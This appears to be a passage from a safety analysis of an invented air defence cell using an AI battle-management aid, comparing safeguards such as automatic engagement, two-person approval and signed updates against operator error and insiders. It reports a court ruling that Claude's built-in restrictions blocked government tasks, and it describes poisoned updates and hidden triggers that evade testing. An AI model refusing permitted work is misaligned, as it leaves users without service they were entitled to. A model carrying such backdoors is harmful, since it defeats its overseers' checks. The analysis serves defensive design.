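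A second designation, under a broader 2018 law, survived. On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

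Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word refers to subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not apply to a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one, based on the court's record in earlier cases. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

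A safety analyst can treat the courts' findings about access as compatible, because a supplier may be unable to access a deployed model and still shape the next version through training. The D.C. Circuit majority made this point when it wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Refusing updates would block this route for the supplier's influence, but the cell's aid would gradually become outdated as the threat changed.

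As in STPA, the majority considered what a supplier does, whatever its motive. But motive affects the probabilities, because a hostile supplier could make the aid fail at the worst moment. Whether a restriction the supplier has disclosed applies depends on the task, so a commander can plan around it if both sides agree on what it covers. The disagreement over the operation abroad suggests that they may not agree.

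Removing a restriction can also create a hazard. If Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability, using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare could increase the risk of H-2. The court rulings don't settle whether Anthropic was right. That would require testing Claude on the intended task.

Changing suppliers wouldn't remove the insider problem either. The new company would also train the model and write its updates, so the analyst would have to examine the same access points again. A supplier that accepts every lawful use may still employ a malicious engineer or miss poisoned data.

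## Choosing safeguards against both dangers

The people who run the invented air defence cell have to choose safeguards no matter who supplies the battle management aid. Most safeguards that reduce one failure make another more likely. An analyst can compare safeguards on four failures: the operator rejects a sound recommendation, the operator follows a faulty one, a malicious insider works at the console, or a malicious insider works upstream of it, for instance on software updates or track data.

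| Safeguard | Sound recommendation rejected | Faulty recommendation followed | Insider at the console | Insider upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response deadline | Fewer lost to delay | More, if operators cut checks short | Little effect | Little effect |
| Automatic engagement after a deadline | Fewer, because silence no longer blocks a shot | More | Can't block a shot by stalling, but can let a wrong one through that way | Much more dangerous |
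| Two-person approval | More | Fewer, if the two people have different evidence | Can't force a shot alone, but can block one | Little help if both people see the same false data |
| Independent sensing | Fewer | Fewer | Makes a false excuse easier to disprove | Helps if the insider can't reach both sources |
| Signed and tested updates | Little effect | Fewer, unless they delay an urgent correction | No effect | Helps against changes made after signing |
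| Access limits | Little effect | More, if operators can't correct a wrong label | Fewer ways to do harm | Helps |
| Recorded reasons for rejection | Fewer, but also fewer justified rejections | More, if rejecting takes more work than approving | Gives investigators a claim to check | Can help reveal a corrupted aid |
| Drills with wrong recommendations | More, if crews learn to distrust the aid | Fewer | Little effect | Crews are more likely to notice a corrupted aid |

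### When time runs out

A response deadline is a rule that the operator must decide within a set time. In the cell, the operator's check takes 30 seconds on average and overruns the available 40 seconds 10.6% of the time. If a stricter deadline cut the average to 25 seconds, overruns would fall to 3.0%, but hurried operators might misjudge more tracks. If they misjudged 15% instead of 10%, the share of correctly flagged threats that the cell loses would fall only from 19.5% to 17.6%, while the share of wrong recommendations that operators approve would rise from 8.9% to 14.5%. Delivering the recommendation 10 seconds earlier would work much better, because it would cut overruns to 0.6% without hurrying operators.

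Someone also has to decide what happens when the deadline expires. Johnson and colleagues list "safe fail" as one of four types of safeguard, meaning that a system stays safe even when it fails. An air defence cell has no safe state to fall back on, because firing and holding fire can both lead to deaths. Passing the decision to the supervisor after 35 seconds is a compromise, but it would happen in 27% of cases. The supervisor would then have five seconds, which is enough only if they have been following the track all along.

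The alternative is automatic engagement, in which the aid fires just before the 40 seconds run out unless the operator has rejected its recommendation. The table covers only the tracks the aid flags on the quiet day and during the raid from earlier sections.

| Per 1,000 tracks | Quiet day: wrong engagements | Quiet day: threats lost | Raid: wrong engagements | Raid: threats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
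| Hold fire when time runs out | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 92.6 |
| Fire when time runs out | 3.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 42.5 |

In the raid, automatic engagement stops 50 more threats but causes one more wrong engagement. On the quiet day, it stops one more threat but causes two more wrong engagements. If missing a threat is as bad as a wrong engagement, the cell should switch automatic engagement on for the raid and off afterwards.

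### The last check on a corrupted aid

Those figures assume that no one has tampered with the aid. Suppose an insider has corrupted an update so that the aid flags 20% of harmless tracks instead of 2%. On the quiet day, it now recommends firing at 198 harmless aircraft. If the operator can keep up with the recommendations, the cell engages about 18 of those aircraft when firing requires approval and 39 when firing is automatic.

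The operator probably can't keep up with that many flags. If the flags arrive too fast for the operator to finish any checks, a cell that needs approval engages none of the 198 aircraft, and no missiles either. A cell with automatic engagement fires at all 198, or as many as it has interceptors for. The insider can succeed just by keeping the operator busy, without deceiving them.

Automatic engagement therefore removes both the hesitant operator and the last check on a corrupted aid. An insider could also tamper with the deadline setting. If a technician shortened it from 40 seconds to 10, the operator would finish fewer than 1% of checks in time, even though the screen would still show a "reject" button.

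To reduce this danger, the cell could fire automatically only if a sensor outside the aid's control also reports a threat, or only at objects moving faster than any aircraft can. The phantom ballistic missile in the 2003 Hornet shootdown showed that speed alone isn't enough. The launcher could also stop after, say, four automatic shots until a person resets it. The corrupted update could then cause at most four wrong engagements before somebody had to check. In a real raid, the cap would stop the defence after four shots unless the supervisor reset it promptly, so crews would need to practise resetting it.

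### What the rules require of human judgment

The Department of Defense would treat a cell with automatic engagement as an autonomous weapon system, because it could select and engage a target without further action by an operator. This applies even if the cell normally waits for approval, since Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that have both automatic and approval modes. A programme that relies on the exemption for supervised defences must document its decision to do so. Under the directive's definition of supervision, operators must also be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a 10-second window would hardly meet that requirement.

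The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. As War on the Rocks points out, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Its central requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request more input from its operators if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits they intended. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give clear feedback on the system's status. A display that met this last requirement would have warned the Gettysburg's new watch that the identification equipment was faulty. The directive counts human error and enemy infiltration of the supply chain as causes of "failure", so an analyst who follows it has to consider both honest mistakes and sabotage.

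These rules come from the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described as the latest in March. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by about 3 September and yearly reviews after that, so an analyst should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't specify whether correction must be possible before a weapon fires.

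It is also unclear how far the directive covers a separate battle management aid. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues and prioritises targets, but it excludes systems that aren't weapons. CSIS argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile rather than to the software that directs it, and wants the update to cover both. Without that change, a programme might field an aid as planning software and skip the tests that a weapon needs.

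According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The committee finished its draft on 10 June, and Congress could still change it.

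Allied rules are similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. A related British policy document refers to "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how many seconds an operator needs, what evidence the operator should see or how many people must agree, so the analyst has to turn them into testable requirements.

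According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Annett and Giordano call passive monitoring insufficient. They propose mandatory human checkpoints, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy for the AI when time is short. An air defence engagement is both high-risk and urgent, so their principle doesn't settle what the cell should do.

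### Two-person approval

The cell's supervisor can currently only object. Under two-person approval, nothing launches until both people approve, which mainly protects against a single insider who wants to cause a wrong engagement.

Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that an enemy has compromised any one person. If the two cases were independent, the chance that both people are compromised would be 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. But the same recruiter may approach both, or a stolen password may work at both consoles. If 5% of compromises reach both people, the chance is

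0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. That is still roughly 20 times better than relying on one person. Nearly all of what remains comes from shared compromises, so halving the chance of compromising each person only lowers the figure to 25 in a million. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% lowers it to 11. Separate passwords and randomly assigned pairs may therefore achieve more than stricter vetting.

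The rule instead helps an insider who wants a missile to get through. Either person can block the shot, and the chance that at least one of two people is compromised is almost twice the chance for one person.

Honest mistakes add far more. If each person wrongly withholds approval 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, sound engagements fail

1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%

of the time. In the fault tree, the chance that a missile gets through rises from 14.4% to 23.0%. If the two people always made the same mistakes, sound engagements would still fail only 10% of the time, but the second person would no longer catch any of the first one's wrong approvals.

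Other voting rules produce a different mix of mistakes. The table applies when each person has enough time to decide and, independently of the others, wrongly approves 10% of bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones.

| Who must approve | Sound recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved | Can one insider force a recommended shot? | Can one insider block a shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
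| One person | 10% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% | No | Yes |
| Either of two | 1% | 19% | Yes | No |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | No | No |

Requiring approval from two of three people looks best, but it needs a third trained person on every watch, and three people who read the same faulty display may all make the same mistake. It also works better under a deadline. If everyone checks at the same time and has 40 seconds, the cell loses 35% of correctly flagged threats when both of two people must approve, about 10% when two of three must, and 19.5% when only one person checks.

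### A second source of evidence

Independent sensing is the only safeguard in the first table that reduces both kinds of honest mistake. A camera or a neighbouring unit's radar can correct an operator who is about to reject a recommendation to fire at a missile, or one who is about to fire at a jet.

The two sources have to stay separate all the way to the operator's screen. If the same software merges them, a technician with access to that software can falsify both. The sources will sometimes disagree, and if resolving a disagreement takes an extra 5 seconds, the operator runs out of time in 27% of those cases. The commander should therefore decide in advance which source the operator should follow.

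Johnson and colleagues also suggest "metacognition", in which an AI system monitors itself for faults and could notice when an operator is tired or inattentive. This could catch a failing sensor, but it offers little protection against an insider who alters the recommendations, because the same person may also have altered the self-check.

### Updates and access

A digital signature is a code that a developer computes from an update using a secret key. The cell's computer checks it with a matching public key and refuses any file that has changed since the developer signed it. This blocks an update that a technician alters on its way to the cell. It doesn't help if the training data were already corrupt, because the poisoned model then arrives with a valid signature. Anyone who can use the signing key also becomes a much greater insider risk, because they could sign a malicious update.

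Testing can catch some of what signatures miss, but a tester needs about 30,000 randomly chosen tracks for a 95% chance of including a trigger that appears in one track out of 10,000. A trigger that an attacker saves for the day of the raid won't appear in recorded tracks.

The directive requires new tests after a change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. It also requires programmes to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Both requirements are reasonable, but a corrupted update could also be installed quickly through the route meant for corrections. One solution is to let the cell return immediately to an earlier approved version without new testing, while anything new goes through the full process.

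The presidential memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI among the main provisions of the 2026 defence act. Neither measure would stop a government employee from knowingly approving a bad update.

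Access limits guard against tampering by dividing the work, so that nobody who writes an update can also approve it and nobody who operates the console can edit its logs. They can't stop an operator from maliciously rejecting a recommendation, and they can get in the way of honest work. For example, barring operators from relabeling tracks could prevent one from disguising a missile as a friendly jet, but it would also prevent them from correcting the aid when it swaps two labels. A reasonable compromise is to let an operator's correction take effect at once and alert the supervisor.

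### Recording reasons and counting rejections

An operator who rejects a recommendation could choose a reason from a short list, such as known friendly traffic, conflicting evidence or too little time. A saboteur can lie, but investigators can check a claim that a friendly jet was due back against the flight schedule.

If operators have to explain a rejection before they can deal with the next track, but can approve with one button press, approving becomes the easier choice. The system should therefore ask for explanations afterwards, including for a sample of approvals.

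Monitoring how often operators reject recommendations is more controversial. The main argument for it is that it can reveal a faulty aid. Suppose a bad update doubles the share of harmless tracks the aid flags, from 2% to 4%. On the quiet day, a careful operator's rejections rise from about 19 to 37 per 1,000 tracks. That number usually varies by only about four by chance, so even a single cell would have good reason to suspect the update. Monitoring rejections would not reveal an update that made the aid miss missiles, because operators can't reject a recommendation they never receive.

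The argument against monitoring is that commanders will use rejection counts to judge people, and operators who fear punishment will approve bad advice to keep their counts low. If these operators approved half of the flags they would otherwise reject, they would make about 18 rejections per 1,000 tracks after the bad update, almost exactly the normal number. The update would go unnoticed, and wrong engagements would rise from about 4 to 22.

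This objection is strong against scoring individuals but weak against monitoring the aid. Analysts can pool rejections by software version and type of traffic, without names. They can review an individual decision when later evidence shows what the track was, and treat wrong approvals the same way as wrong rejections. The cell would lose little by giving up individual scores, since a malicious operator who blocks one engagement doesn't stand out in them.

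Reviewers should also record justified rejections as near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository included cases in which an operator stopped a wrong engagement, analysts would have some of the evidence that accident files leave out.

### Drills with wrong recommendations

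In these drills, instructors insert faulty recommendations into an exercise to see whether the crew catches them. If every recommendation in the drill is wrong, an operator who rejects everything gets a perfect score and learns a dangerous habit. A useful drill mixes sound and faulty recommendations, including sound ones that look odd, and scores the crew separately on each type.

Crews should find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong and what evidence would have revealed it. Otherwise, they may learn only that the aid makes mistakes, and reject more of its advice whether or not it is correct. The faults should also resemble the aid's actual faults, such as labels that swap when two tracks cross.

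Drills run on the real console create their own hazard. In the fictional system that Pereira and colleagues analysed, a test command could reach live weapons just after the crew switched from the simulator. This would be especially dangerous if the drill included a deliberately wrong recommendation to fire at a friendly jet. Physically disconnecting the launchers during drills prevents this, but leaves the airfield undefended unless another unit takes over.

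### Testing whether a safeguard works

Before testing a safeguard, the analyst should write down what result would count as failure, for both sound and faulty recommendations. Otherwise a deadline that speeds up decisions can look like a success even if it doubles the number of wrong approvals.

The simplest test is to replay the same tracks to similar crews, some with the safeguard and some without it. If the safeguard cuts the share of sound recommendations that crews reject from 10% to 5%, the analyst needs about 435 sound recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

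Two-person approval also needs a test of whether the two people's mistakes are independent. Suppose an operator and a supervisor separately judge the same 200 wrong recommendations, and each approves 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both approve about two, or 1%. If they both approve 12, the joint error rate is 6%, six times as high. The analyst should then look at what the 12 have in common, which may be a single confusing feature of the display.

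To test safeguards against insiders, a team can use ordinary staff accounts to try tampering at each access point, from the training data to the logs. The analyst records which attempts succeeded and how long it took anyone to notice. If the cell's computer accepts even one altered update, the signature check has failed. To test safeguards against automatic engagement, the team can load a corrupted aid into a simulator, keep the crew busy with radio traffic, and count the simulated launches before somebody stops them.

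This shows how much damage real insiders could do if they tried, which is the figure a commander needs when deciding whether to allow automatic engagement. It does not show how often they will try.

A safeguard can also stop working after it passes testing. For example, two approvers who have worked together for a year may begin to trust each other's judgment and stop checking. The directive therefore requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's environment, data and use before officials approve a system that needs senior review. The presidential memorandum ordered standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days, by about 3 October. Under the Senate committee's draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.
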